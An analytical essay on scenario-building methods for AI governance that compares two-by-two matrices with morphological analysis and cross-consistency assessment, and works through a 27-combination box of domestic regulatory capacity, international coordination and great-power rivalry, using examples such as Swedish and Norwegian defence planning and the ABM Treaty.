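# Morphological analysis and cross-consistency assessment for correlated AI governance variables

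## Why are domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry often put on one axis?

An exploratory scenario describes one way the future could turn out, so that people can prepare for it, without predicting that it will happen. Governments and research groups have written many such scenarios about advanced AI. Many of them have to specify three political conditions: how well states can regulate the AI developers on their own soil, how far states have bound themselves to common rules, and how hard the great powers are competing. These conditions tend to move together, so scenario builders often combine two or all three into one scale that runs from something like "strong governance" to "weak governance". Two families of methods keep them separate. One uses a morphological box, a table that lists every variable's possible values so that builders can form every combination. The other, cross-impact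 scoring, rates how strongly each condition influences the others.

### Scenarios and the two-by-two matrix

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British civil servants from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), sets scenarios at least five years ahead, and more often ten to twenty. Forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system will keep operating the same way, while scenarios cover periods long enough that the system itself may change. According to the manual, no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will.

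Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, defines a scenario more simply as a set of parameters fixed at particular values, often with a narrative attached. This definition is more useful for comparing methods because it separates the parameter values from the narrative.

The parameters usually come from a list of critical uncertainties, which are drivers of change that matter a great deal to the question at hand and have very uncertain outcomes. In GO-Science's recommended procedure, workshop participants brainstorm drivers, plot them on a chart of importance against certainty, and keep those that are both important and uncertain. Important drivers with a predictable course can still appear in the narratives as background that all the scenarios share.

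To make a two-by-two matrix, participants turn each critical uncertainty into an axis between two opposite outcomes. They choose two of these axes, cross them, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. An example from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) crosses the pace of technological adoption with the level of social cohesion. Fast adoption with low cohesion gives a fragmented world of tech elites and marginalised communities, while slow adoption with high cohesion gives a united society that stagnates technologically.

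Both guides add the condition that the two axes should be independent of each other, which matters a lot for AI governance. UNDP describes this as no overlap in scope or effects. If two axes rose and fell together, two of the four quadrants would describe worlds that few participants could believe in, and the matrix would shrink to a line with one scenario at each end.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a matrix of this kind about AI governance in 2024. Its Global Strategy Group met on 15 and 16 October to discuss the futures of global AI governance, using a set of foresight scenarios to structure the meeting (OECD, 2024). OECD staff crossed "safety and responsibility" with "inclusion and access". Governance achieves both aims in the ideal scenario and neither in the worst case, and in each of the other two quadrants it sacrifices one aim to the other.

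Both of these axes measure what governance delivers, not who governs or by what means. "Evolving global power dynamics" appears only as half of a sub-theme for discussion under every scenario. The worst case could come about because national regulators are weak, because states never agreed on anything, or because a race overrode both regulation and agreement. The matrix puts all three in the same quadrant. That may be enough for a day and a half of informal discussion, but a scenario builder who wants to know which failure to prepare for needs variables that describe the causes.

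### Three variables and their values

The table below defines the three variables so that a change in one does not, by definition alone, change another.

| Variable | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | The ability of the states that host leading AI developers to make binding rules for them and enforce those rules | **Weak:** host governments lack the powers, staff or information to make developers comply. **Partial:** they can compel some developers, or all of them on some matters only. **Strong:** they can compel any leading developer, up to halting a release. |
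| Coordination | The extent to which states hold common, binding commitments on AI | **None:** at most, states share declarations and voluntary principles. **Limited:** legally binding commitments exist, but among few states or on narrow subjects. **Binding:** the leading AI states share legally binding commitments that cover the most advanced systems. |
| Rivalry | The intensity of strategic competition over AI between great powers | **Low:** the powers do not treat a lead in AI as a strategic prize. **Managed:** they compete for the lead but do not try to cripple each other's AI programmes. **Intense:** each treats the other's progress as a threat and works to obstruct it. |

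Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The treaty raises coordination. Domestic capacity concerns whether inspectors in either country can get into a data centre and make a company stop, and rivalry concerns whether the two governments keep trying to weaken each other's chip industries. The definitions therefore allow binding coordination with weak domestic capacity, as when both countries sign the treaty but their inspectors can't enforce it. Similarly, "managed" rivalry describes how the powers behave, and they may hold back out of prudence without having signed anything.

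Domestic capacity also differs from strictness, because a government with capable agencies may choose light rules and one without them may pass strict rules that nobody obeys. According to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, governments would have to build up technical expertise throughout their institutions, policy processes quick enough to follow the technology, and better foresight. CFG also points out that most frontier AI comes from outside the European Union, which is why the definition counts only the states that host the leading developers. A strong regulator in any other country does not change the variable's value.

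*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern trained AI models while they are running, offers some evidence that domestic regulation and international coordination are different jobs that call for different main tools. It rates twenty mechanisms by the part each would play in several governance scenarios. Seven are primary levers under domestic regulation and five under bilateral or multilateral coordination, with only one on both lists. Every mechanism that is primary on only one list has a supporting role on the other.

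### Why the three move together

Correlation here means that variables tend to move together, which makes some combinations rarer but not impossible. Each pair of the three variables has at least one plausible causal link.

Domestic capacity probably helps coordination. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects only narrow windows for international cooperation, and argues that the United States is most likely to use them if it already has governance practices that demonstrably work. The paper doesn't test this claim, which is part of its argument that the United States should prioritize domestic governance. The claim still makes sense, because a government that cannot inspect its own developers has little to offer in a negotiation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a related point in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), a report on a workshop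 that a Canadian think tank held with the Canadian government. They think that avoiding the worst global risks will likely take cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. The effectiveness of such an agreement would depend largely on how well each government can control its own firms.

Rivalry tends to reduce coordination. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which surveys international AI governance as of March 2026, cites Csernatoni's view that AI's central place in geopolitics creates first-order cooperation problems. The survey adds that states now use AI governance itself to compete, and gives China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the reach of the EU's AI Act beyond Europe as examples. A government has good reason not to agree to a proposed rule if it suspects that a rival is using the rule to gain an advantage.

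Rivalry can weaken or strengthen domestic capacity. It may weaken regulation because a government that fears falling behind is reluctant to slow its own companies. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes American policy as having moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and more unregulated approach, with global leadership as the aim. This is a change in willingness to regulate, which becomes a loss of capacity if legal powers lapse and expert staff leave.

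But rivalry may also lead the state to control firms more tightly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a path called the US National Project, in which the American government helps domestic companies with security, puts export controls on AI, and then becomes heavily involved in development, resulting in American global dominance. The paper contrasts this with a "Light-Touch" path of private development under limited government intervention. The National Project is a projection, but it rests on the familiar idea that a government which sees AI as a strategic asset will want control over the companies that make it.

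Whether a single axis fits depends largely on which of these two effects is stronger. If rivalry weakens regulation, all the links agree. Strong capacity, binding coordination and low rivalry occur together, as do weak capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry, so a single scale from strong to weak governance fits fairly well. If rivalry tightens state control, the links conflict. Intense rivalry then goes with strong capacity and little coordination, although strong capacity on its own would favour coordination, so no single scale can fit all three links.

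### Two axes and one place for politics

The instructions for building a matrix make it almost natural to merge capacity, coordination and rivalry. GO-Science tells participants to sort their axes into two independent categories, such as technological and social changes. If no two uncertainties stand out, participants may create "overarching axes of uncertainty from a cluster". A group applying this advice to AI would use one axis for technology, leaving capacity, coordination and rivalry in the other category. Because these three are correlated, crossing any two of them would break the independence rule, whereas merging them into an overarching political axis satisfies every instruction.

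UNDP's guide makes the problem worse. It says that drivers with many interdependencies are often high-impact, but it requires the final two to be independent. The uncertainties most worth putting on an axis are therefore the most likely to depend on each other.

Most of the AI scenario sets discussed here have an axis for technology, usually capability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the pace of AI development and the capabilities it may bring "perhaps the most fundamental uncertainty". Their other two variables are how controllable the systems are and how many developers share the frontier, so government has no variable of its own and appears in their scenarios as a response to events. CFG places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, and also has no axis for governance.

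When a scenario matrix does use its second axis for politics, that axis combines several political variables. In the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), one axis is the pace and breadth of technology adoption. The other runs from a stable, predictable and rules-based global order to a volatile, conflict-prone and fragmented one, which puts common rules and great-power conflict on the same axis. The Forum had also asked 25 chief strategy officers which trends would most affect multinational companies. The top two answers correspond to the matrix's axes: the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies (72%) and geoeconomic fragmentation (52%). Rising government intervention in the economy, the closest item on the list to domestic capacity, came third with 32%, and a two-axis matrix has no separate axis for it.

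Scenario builders can avoid this bundling by leaving technology out. Shine and Karunska (2025) present another Forum project, on business competitiveness in 2030, whose four scenarios use separate axes for geopolitical volatility and regulatory stringency. These are roughly similar to rivalry and domestic capacity. But the matrix then leaves out variation in technology, which few AI scenario writers would accept.

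A shortage of axes cannot be the whole explanation, however, because GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six critical uncertainties and still combines coordination and rivalry in one of them, "global cooperation". At the low end of this scale, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict. At the high end, nations agree on shared governance standards while strategic competition and militarisation persist. Rivalry and coordination therefore coexist at the high end, yet the scale gives them a single score. None of the six uncertainties measures how well host states can regulate their developers.

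The same team handled correlation in opposite ways when it revised an earlier set of uncertainties. It merged constraints on AI progress, such as shortages of computing power, into capability because of their "more direct correlation". But it separated labour displacement from adoption, even though it expected low adoption to limit displacement, to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. Both decisions are defensible, but they differ on whether correlation justifies merging variables. Scenario builders face the same choice with domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry, which also tend to move together.

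## How does a morphological box list combinations and remove the inconsistent ones?

A scenario builder using a morphological box lists every combination of values for domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry, then removes those that could not occur. The builder considers correlation between the variables only during removal, as a reason to doubt particular combinations. There is therefore no need to decide at the start whether the variables are correlated strongly enough to merge.

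### Where the method came from

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky wanted to survey every possible solution to a problem, including those he would not have thought of. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes an exercise he published in 1948 on designing a new type of telescope. Each row of his table listed the alternatives for one feature, such as the recording device or the way the optics act on the light. Choosing one alternative from every row gave one type of telescope, and multiplying the numbers of alternatives in the rows gave the number of types. Zwicky also used six variables to sort 576 theoretically possible propulsion systems.

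Researchers began using the method for scenario work in the 1960s. Theodore Taylor, a nuclear weapons designer, used it at the Stanford Research Institute in 1967 to study nuclear threats from non-state groups. Russell Rhyne built on Taylor's study to develop a general scenario technique, which he called field anomaly relaxation, a term borrowed from mechanical engineering. Álvarez and Ritchey are a little critical of the new name, but they credit Rhyne with the present layout, in which each variable heads a column, and with the practice of checking every pair of values for consistency. Rhyne did all this by hand, which often led to mistakes.

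Tom Ritchey began writing software for the method in 1995 at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In *Wicked Problems*, Ritchey (2011) explains that Swedish planners had spent decades preparing for a Soviet invasion, and when that threat disappeared they needed a way to handle hundreds or thousands of possible developments. He has since run more than 100 projects with the software and now directs a consultancy in the field. He also wrote most of the detailed literature on the procedure, so his general statements are worth checking against cases worked through by other people.

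### Choosing the variables and their values

In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen follows five steps taken from Zwicky: state the problem, choose the variables and their possible values, set them out in a box, remove the inconsistent combinations, and select from the rest. In practice, groups go back and forth between these steps, because participants often notice that a variable is badly defined only when they try to judge it against another.

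The method has no formal limit on the number of variables. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017), which applies it to the discovery of extraterrestrial life, reports that Rhyne stopped at six or seven. With more than that, people can't hold a whole combination in mind and see it as one situation. Three variables are well below that number.

The values of each variable should be exhaustive, so that every state the variable could be in falls under one of them, and they should overlap as little as possible. Johansen suggests fixing the two extremes first and then deciding how many steps to put between them.

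The governance variables mostly pass this test, though some futures are hard to place. If the United States can halt any release by an American company but China can't do the same to its own developers, the host states can compel some developers and not others, which is partial capacity. A harder case is a broad AI treaty that a hundred countries have ratified but the United States and China have refused to sign. It isn't binding coordination, because the leading AI states are missing, and it doesn't quite fit limited coordination if "limited" means few states or narrow subjects. The builder has to read "limited" as including any binding agreement without a leading AI state. Otherwise the box has no place for this future, and the gap would be easy to miss.

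Participants often disagree about how many values a variable needs. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, recommends starting with the longer list and settling the number later. If participants judge two neighbouring values the same way against everything else in the box, they can merge them. If a value is so broad that they keep answering "it depends", they should split it.

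### Counting combinations and pairs

The number of combinations is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Six variables with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many for a workshop to discuss one by one.

In cross-consistency assessment (CCA), analysts judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. If two values cannot coexist, every combination that contains both is impossible. N variables form N(N − 1)/2 pairs of variables. Two variables with v₁ and v₂ values form a grid of v₁ × v₂ cells, one for each pair of values. The total number of cells to judge is the sum of these products over all pairs of variables. Six variables with four values each form 15 pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 cells each, or 240 cells in total.

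| Box | Variable pairs | Cells to judge | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables of 3 values (the governance box) | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 variables of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values | 10 | 144 | 768 |
| 6 variables of 4 values | 15 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 7 variables of 4 values | 21 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 variables of 4 values | 36 | 576 | 262,144 |

A seventh variable of four values multiplies the number of combinations by four but adds only 96 cells to judge. Each judgement also affects more combinations in a larger box. With six variables of four values, any pair of values appears in 256 combinations, so judging one pair "impossible" removes a sixteenth of the box, even if the judgement is mistaken.

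The governance box has 27 pairwise cells and 27 combinations, so judging pairs saves no labour. For three variables of equal length, the break-even point is three values each. With two values each there would be 12 cells and 8 combinations, and with four there would be 48 cells and 64 combinations. A group could instead read all 27 combinations and cross out those it disbelieves.

Judging pairs is still useful because it leaves a record of why combinations were removed. Someone who rejects a whole combination, such as weak capacity with binding coordination and intense rivalry, may not say which part is the problem. Someone who rejects a pair identifies the two values that clash and gives a reason, so a critic who disagrees with the reason can see at once which combinations to restore. Ritchey advises writing the reasons down during the session, because people soon forget or confuse them.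 Readers will ask why the group thought one pair impossible and whether it really believes another is possible. The Swedish Morphological Society's *MA/Carma* (2005), a guide to Ritchey's software, shows a text field behind every cell for recording these reasons.

### Judging a pair

In one of Ritchey's Swedish projects, the national rescue services agency wanted to assess how well local services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The working groups, which included fire chiefs and engineers, built the box in the table above, which has 768 combinations and 144 cells. Its variables included the levels of planning and training and the equipment available.

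For each cell, the workshop leader asks whether two values are compatible. In a rescue service example, the answer was yes for a full preparedness plan and a broad programme of joint training, which make an ideal pair, and no for a full plan and basic education only. Participants may use causal arguments to reach a verdict, but the answers record only whether two values can coexist, not which influences the other. Cross-impact scoring does record the direction of influence.

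Ritchey marks each pair of values with a hyphen if the two fit together, a K if the pairing is possible but borderline, and an X if it is impossible. Only an X removes combinations, while a K leaves them in the solution space with a warning. Zwicky and Rhyne used only "possible" and "impossible" because they could not manage more grades by hand. Software allows any number of grades, but Ritchey warns against using finer grades than the participants' knowledge can support.

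Participants should also say what kind of obstacle an X stands for. Ritchey distinguishes three kinds: formal, empirical and normative.

A formal constraint is a contradiction between concepts, which people can recognise without knowing anything about the world. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) gives an example from a study of Sweden's bomb-shelter programme after the Cold War. The study's ten variables gave more than 500,000 combinations, and the paper presents a six-variable extract with 2,304. One variable was the policy's orientation, and one option was to give everyone the same shelter quality. Another was geographical priority, and one option was to build only in the largest cities. A government cannot give everyone the same shelters and also build them only in the largest cities.

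Empirical constraints depend on what people know about the world. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, participants ruled out preventing earthquakes as a strategy, since builders can reduce the damage but nobody can yet stop the earthquake. An empirical X can become wrong when technology or politics changes, while a formal X stays correct unless someone changes the definitions.

Normative constraints concern what people find acceptable. The Swedish fire chiefs agreed that the state could issue specialised equipment to almost every rescue service, but they considered it bad policy to do so without the accompanying training. Other normative constraints are ethical. For instance, an education ministry in Asia had to consider whether schools should assess pupils' moral values and, if so, for what purposes.

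In his 2002 introduction, Ritchey allows only formal and empirical judgements at first, so that a group finds out what is possible before discussing what is desirable. For exploratory scenarios I would be stricter still, and

 leave normative constraints out altogether. A workshop that crossed out intense rivalry without any coordination because nobody wanted it would be deleting a future that governments need to prepare for.

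### Direct and indirect links

Before judging the cells in a grid, a group should ask whether the two variables constrain each other directly. Ritchey calls two variables connected if at least one value of the first is incompatible with at least one value of the second. If they are not connected, the group leaves the whole grid open.

An X between two variables should record only a direct constraint. Two variables may seem to constrain each other only because both are linked to a third, and the box already contains those links. If participants add an X between the two, they count the same obstacle twice and lose combinations that were possible. According to Ritchey, newcomers easily make this mistake because they look for incompatibilities in every grid.

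In the governance box, the risky grid is the one for capacity and rivalry. An X between strong capacity and intense rivalry would remove the worlds in which capable governments compete fiercely and have signed few or no agreements. The US National Project, with its heavy state involvement in AI development, is roughly a world of this kind. Someone might justify the X by arguing that capable governments will negotiate binding rules, and that binding rules cannot survive intense rivalry. Both steps of this argument depend on coordination, and if binding coordination is incompatible with intense rivalry, an X in the grid for coordination and rivalry already records this.

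Some constraints involve three values at once, so judgements on pairs cannot express them. For example, weak capacity might be compatible with binding coordination only when rivalry is low, because governments that do not fear each other care less about inspections. In *Wicked Problems*, Ritchey says that a pair should normally stay if it is possible under at least some circumstances. The group would then keep the pair and individually remove the two doubtful combinations, those with managed and intense rivalry. If most constraints in a box are of this kind, he suggests moving to a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to causal links.

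### Do the variables have to be independent?

The guides to two-by-two matrices require independent axes, and some users of morphological boxes ask for something similar. Voros wants variables that are as "orthogonal" as possible, so that the box covers the widest range of possibilities. Johansen also lists independence among the qualities of a good variable.

Ritchey rejects this as a general requirement. Critics called the bomb-shelter model bad modelling because two of its variables contradicted each other by definition. Ritchey agrees that they did, but does not think this made the modelling bad. One variable came from an economic and technical feasibility study and the other from a government policy programme, so the contradiction showed that two parts of Swedish planning conflicted. If the modellers had removed it at the start, they would have lost one of the things the study was meant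 to find.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "independent". Voros expects some combinations to be inconsistent even when the variables are chosen carefully, and Johansen asks for many internal connections as well as independence. Both positions make sense if independence means only that the variables' definitions should not overlap, but not if it means that the variables never constrain each other. Ritchey uses "orthogonal" in the stronger sense, for two variables whose values are all compatible. A fully orthogonal box would be useless for his purposes, because fixing one variable would not rule out any values of the others. He requires every variable to be connected to at least one other, which takes at least N − 1 connected pairs for N variables.

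The definitions of domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry meet the weaker requirement. The three variables can still constrain each other in practice, and the box relies on those constraints to remove inconsistent combinations.

But Ritchey's defence of overlapping definitions is less helpful for the governance variables, because a scenario builder writes their definitions, whereas his contradictory variables came from two real documents. Suppose the builder had defined binding coordination as a treaty that every signatory can enforce at home. Weak capacity would then contradict it by definition, and the resulting X would reflect only how the builder defined "binding".

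### Working through the governance box

Two examples show how exclusions work. Exclusion A rules out combining weak capacity with binding coordination, on the argument that states will not make or keep serious commitments they cannot enforce at home. Exclusion B rules out combining binding coordination with intense rivalry, on the argument that powers trying to obstruct each other's AI programmes will not accept common limits on their most advanced systems. Both exclusions are empirical, since the definitions allow either pair. They are only illustrative, and it is debatable whether either pair should be marked X or only K.

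| Domestic capacity | Coordination | Low rivalry | Managed rivalry | Intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Weak | Limited | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Weak | Binding | Out (A) | Out (A) | Out (A and B) |
| Partial | None | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Partial | Limited | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Partial | Binding | Kept | Kept | Out (B) |
| Strong | None | Kept | Kept | Kept |
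| Strong | Limited | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Strong | Binding | Kept | Kept | Out (B) |

Exclusion A removes three combinations, one for each level of rivalry, and leaves 24 of the 27. Exclusion B also covers three, one for each level of capacity, but A has already removed the one with weak capacity. B therefore removes two more and leaves 22.

All 18 combinations without binding coordination remain, compared with four of the nine with it. A user can also fix one value and see which values of the other variables are still possible, which is how the Swedish rescue services used their model. For example, if coordination is binding, capacity must be partial or strong and rivalry must be low or managed. If rivalry is intense, coordination must be absent or limited, but capacity can take any value.

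Ritchey observes that when both variables run along a scale, the X marks tend to gather in two opposite corners of the grid, leaving a diagonal band of possible pairs. Merging two correlated variables into one axis reduces that band to a single line. In the governance box, each of the two X marks excludes only one corner. Weak capacity rules out binding coordination, but strong capacity can exist without any coordination, because a state can regulate its own companies well without signing an agreement. Similarly, intense rivalry rules out binding coordination, but states with little rivalry may see no need for a treaty. A single scale would leave out these possible combinations of strong capacity or low rivalry with no coordination.

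With only these two exclusions, partial and strong capacity receive the same marks throughout, as do no coordination and limited coordination, and low and managed rivalry. Under Ritchey's test for superfluous values, the builder could merge each pair, leaving two values per variable. Alternatively, a group might use the K mark to call partial capacity with binding coordination borderline, and call strong capacity with binding coordination a good fit, which would justify keeping partial and strong capacity separate. Values that pass the same consistency checks are also worth keeping separate if they call for different preparations, as limited coordination and no coordination probably do.

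### Is 22 out of 27 too many?

The 22 combinations that remain are 81% of the governance box, so the assessment reduced it by only 19%. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes typical reductions of 90% or even 99%.

Other people's results are in the same range as Ritchey's. Duczynski's *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures* reports on scenarios for an Australian special operations headquarters. Seven variables gave 14,400 combinations, and judging the pairs left 403, or 2.8%. Duczynski was a little disappointed, because Rhyne had said this step normally removes about 999 in every 1,000. Rhyne then applied another filter, in which participants looked at each surviving combination as a whole and rejected about half.

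The number of variables explains much of the difference. A combination of three values contains three pairs, all of which must be consistent, while a combination of nine values contains 36. If a group rules out pairs at the same rate as in the governance box, 2 in 27, and the X marks fall at random, about 79% of combinations survive with three variables, 32% with six and 6% with nine. This calculation is rough because real X marks cluster, but it shows that a group can judge pairs with equal caution and still keep most combinations in a small box and very few in a large one.

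The share of combinations that remains also depends on the subject. Ritchey remarks that models of long-term futures often keep a large share, because it is hard to be confident that something will remain impossible for decades. One of his studies, on making producers responsible for the waste from their products, used a strategy box and a scenario box. The strategy box covered choices that Swedish organisations could control, and the pair judgements cut it from 34,560 combinations to 480, or 1.4%. The scenario box covered outside conditions and had 20,736 combinations. Ritchey considers it risky to prune a box like this by pairs, since what looks improbable today may be true in 5, 10 or 50 years. The group instead picked eight combinations that together used every value in the box.

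Voros goes further and excludes no combination in advance. He argues that in unexplored areas the variables may be related in ways nobody has thought of, so he rejects a combination only after examining it as a whole. This would be very laborious with 14,400 combinations, but 27 can be examined in an afternoon. A builder of the governance box can therefore mark very few pairs as impossible and then read through the remaining combinations one at a time, as Rhyne did with his second filter.

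### A full application in Norwegian defence planning

Johansen describes a small group of experts who judged much more strictly. The Norwegian Chief of Defence needed scenarios for a defence study in 2007, and the group set out to classify every external security challenge the country might face. They chose four variables: the actor behind the challenge, its goal, its method and its means. These had four, four, eight and six values, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values to judge.

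The group ruled out about two thirds of the pairs, which left only 12 combinations, or 1.6% of the total. Johansen then grouped similar combinations into six scenario classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and military peacetime operations. The terrorism class, for example, contains three combinations in which networks or individuals attack infrastructure or the population to win political concessions.

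So few combinations survived partly because the variables all describe a single act, which makes many pairs obviously inconsistent. A business enterprise seeking economic gain does not deny a state access to its own waters, and an individual does not launch a large-scale military operation. By contrast, capacity, coordination and rivalry describe separate conditions, some within a state and some between states, so they rule each other out much less often.

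One of the Norwegian exclusions was far from obvious. The group decided that no state could take military control of Norway's entire territory. Johansen acknowledges that states can do this in general, but the group thought only Russia might have a motive, and judged that it lacked the forces to succeed against Norway and NATO then or in the foreseeable future. The group also removed regime change as a goal, because it thought this would require full control of the territory. In the most serious scenario class that Norwegian planners received, an enemy therefore seizes only part of the country to extract concessions.

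That X rests on an estimate of one country's military strength at one time, but it removed combinations just as completely as a logical contradiction would have. Because the reasoning is on record, a later reader who rates Russia's forces differently can change the mark and see which scenarios return. Johansen recommends testing alternative judgements this way, since a change to any pair can alter the outcome.

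## When is a combination impossible, and when is it only unlikely?

Cross-consistency assessment should remove only impossible combinations. Two values are inconsistent if their definitions contradict each other, or if some mechanism blocks one whenever the other is present. A correlation between domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry only makes some combinations rare, so those should stay. For example, height and weight are correlated in adults, yet plenty of tall people are thin. But a healthy adult who is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms is impossible, because a body that tall cannot function at that weight.

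Ritchey is not quite consistent about improbable pairs. In his table of marks, a pair that is "unlikely or far-fetched" gets a K, the borderline mark that keeps it in the solution space. But the text of the same paper defines empirical incompatibilities as pairs that people consider impossible or highly improbable, which would justify an X for some of the same pairs. The table is the safer guide for exploratory scenarios. The probabilities of the 27 combinations in the governance box add up to 100%, so they average under 4%, and a group that removed every combination that seemed improbable could remove nearly all of them.

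### How exclusions can bring the merged axis back

Suppose a workshop believes that the three variables move together and rules out combinations for that reason. Participants score weak capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry as 1, the middle values as 2, and strong capacity, binding coordination and low rivalry as 3. The rivalry scale is reversed to match the other two. They then mark every pairing of a 1 with a 3 as impossible.

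That takes only six X marks in 27 cells. They rule out weak capacity with binding coordination or low rivalry, strong capacity with no coordination or intense rivalry, no coordination with low rivalry, and binding coordination with intense rivalry. Someone in the room could probably give a plausible argument for each X.

A combination is now ruled out if it contains both a 1 and a 3. Eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2) use only 1s and 2s, and another eight use only 2s and 3s. The combination with three 2s belongs to both groups, so 15 of the 27 remain.

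| Total score | Combinations in the full box | Combinations after the six exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

In the full box, seven very different combinations have a total of 6. One has strong capacity, limited coordination and intense rivalry, and another has weak capacity, limited coordination and low rivalry. After the exclusions, the only combination with a total of 6 is partial capacity, limited coordination and managed rivalry. At every other total, the remaining combinations differ only in which variable is one step ahead of or behind the others. The total therefore describes a combination almost completely, and a scale from 3 to 9 is a merged axis from weak to strong governance.

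The exclusions also create a correlation between the variables. The correlation between any two variables is zero if all 27 combinations have equal weight, but 0.5 if the 15 left after the exclusions have equal weight. Someone who saw only the finished box might mistake this correlation for a finding about world politics, when the workshop participants assumed it at the start.

The X marks have gathered in opposite corners, as Ritchey observed with scaled variables. This made sense in his rescue service model, because one organisation decides on its own planning, training and equipment. But no single organisation sets capacity, coordination and rivalry, so if the marks in the governance box fall into opposite corners, the group should check whether the combinations it marked are impossible or only unlikely.

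The six exclusions also put X marks in every grid, which Ritchey warns is a newcomer's mistake. If the workshop decided that capacity and rivalry affect each other only through coordination, it would remove the two marks between them, and 17 combinations would remain instead of 15. One of the two restored combinations is strong capacity with limited coordination and intense rivalry, a future that planners would want to consider.

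### Four questions to ask about a doubtful pair

A group that is tempted to mark a pair as impossible can ask:

1. Do the definitions of the two values contradict each other?
2. If they do not, what mechanism would stop the values from occurring together, and does it work every time or only usually?
3. Has the pair ever occurred, either in AI or in a field where the same mechanism should apply?
4. Would the mechanism still block the pair in ten years?

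A pair of values should be marked X, for impossible, if the two contradict each other by definition. Otherwise, it should get an X only if the group can name a mechanism that prevents the combination, knows of no case where that mechanism failed, and expects it to last until the date of the scenario. One counterexample is enough to reject an X, but finding none is little evidence for it, because AI has such a short political history.

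### Strong capacity with intense rivalry

These definitions do not conflict. The usual argument for an X is that a government in a race will not hold back its own companies.

Events in the United States in June 2026 contradict this as a general rule. President Trump issued an executive order setting up a framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced models. The order called the framework voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, a Lawfare analysis, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

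Governments use export controls mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals, but here they let Washington stop a domestic company. Rivalry seems to have increased the government's capacity, which is the reverse of the mechanism behind the X.

It is less clear that this amounts to strong capacity. A week before the withdrawal, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order laid the basis for a workable regime but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reported that by September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework. In October the government had still not published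 the framework, and Conner listed which models it covers as an open question.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Strong capacity means being able to compel any leading developer, so the United States probably counts as partial for now. The variable also depends on China's control over its own developers, which we can't infer from the American case.

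The June 2026 case is therefore not a clean example of strong capacity with intense rivalry. But it does show that a government in a race will sometimes halt its own companies' releases. The claim that governments never do this was the only mechanism left that could justify an X, and there is no obvious reason to expect another within ten years. The pair should stay, and it hardly needs a K.

### Binding coordination with intense rivalry

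Here the argument for an X is better, and everything depends on whether mistrust between rivals always prevents a treaty.

During the Cold War, hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union did not rule out legally binding arms control. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side's defences against the other's nuclear missiles. Less than three weeks earlier, the United States had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was supplying with arms. Western governments also restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout these years, much as the United States restricts chip exports to China today.

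The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed in 1972, during détente, but it stayed in force through the much more hostile early 1980s and until the United States withdrew in 2002. The example therefore doesn't rest only on a period of managed rivalry. Compliance was imperfect, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that a radar near Krasnoyarsk had violated the treaty. But both states were bound by the same commitment while they were working against each other, which is enough to show that the pair is possible.

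The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that rivals can agree to limit a strategic technology, so rivalry alone doesn't make an AI treaty impossible. It is weak evidence of how likely an AI treaty would be, because AI is harder to monitor. The United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's missile defences by satellite, but a satellite that finds a data centre can't show which model someone is training inside. Keeping the X, which marks the combination as impossible, would mean arguing that rivals cannot verify limits on AI and still won't be able to in ten years, and that seems a lot to be confident about.

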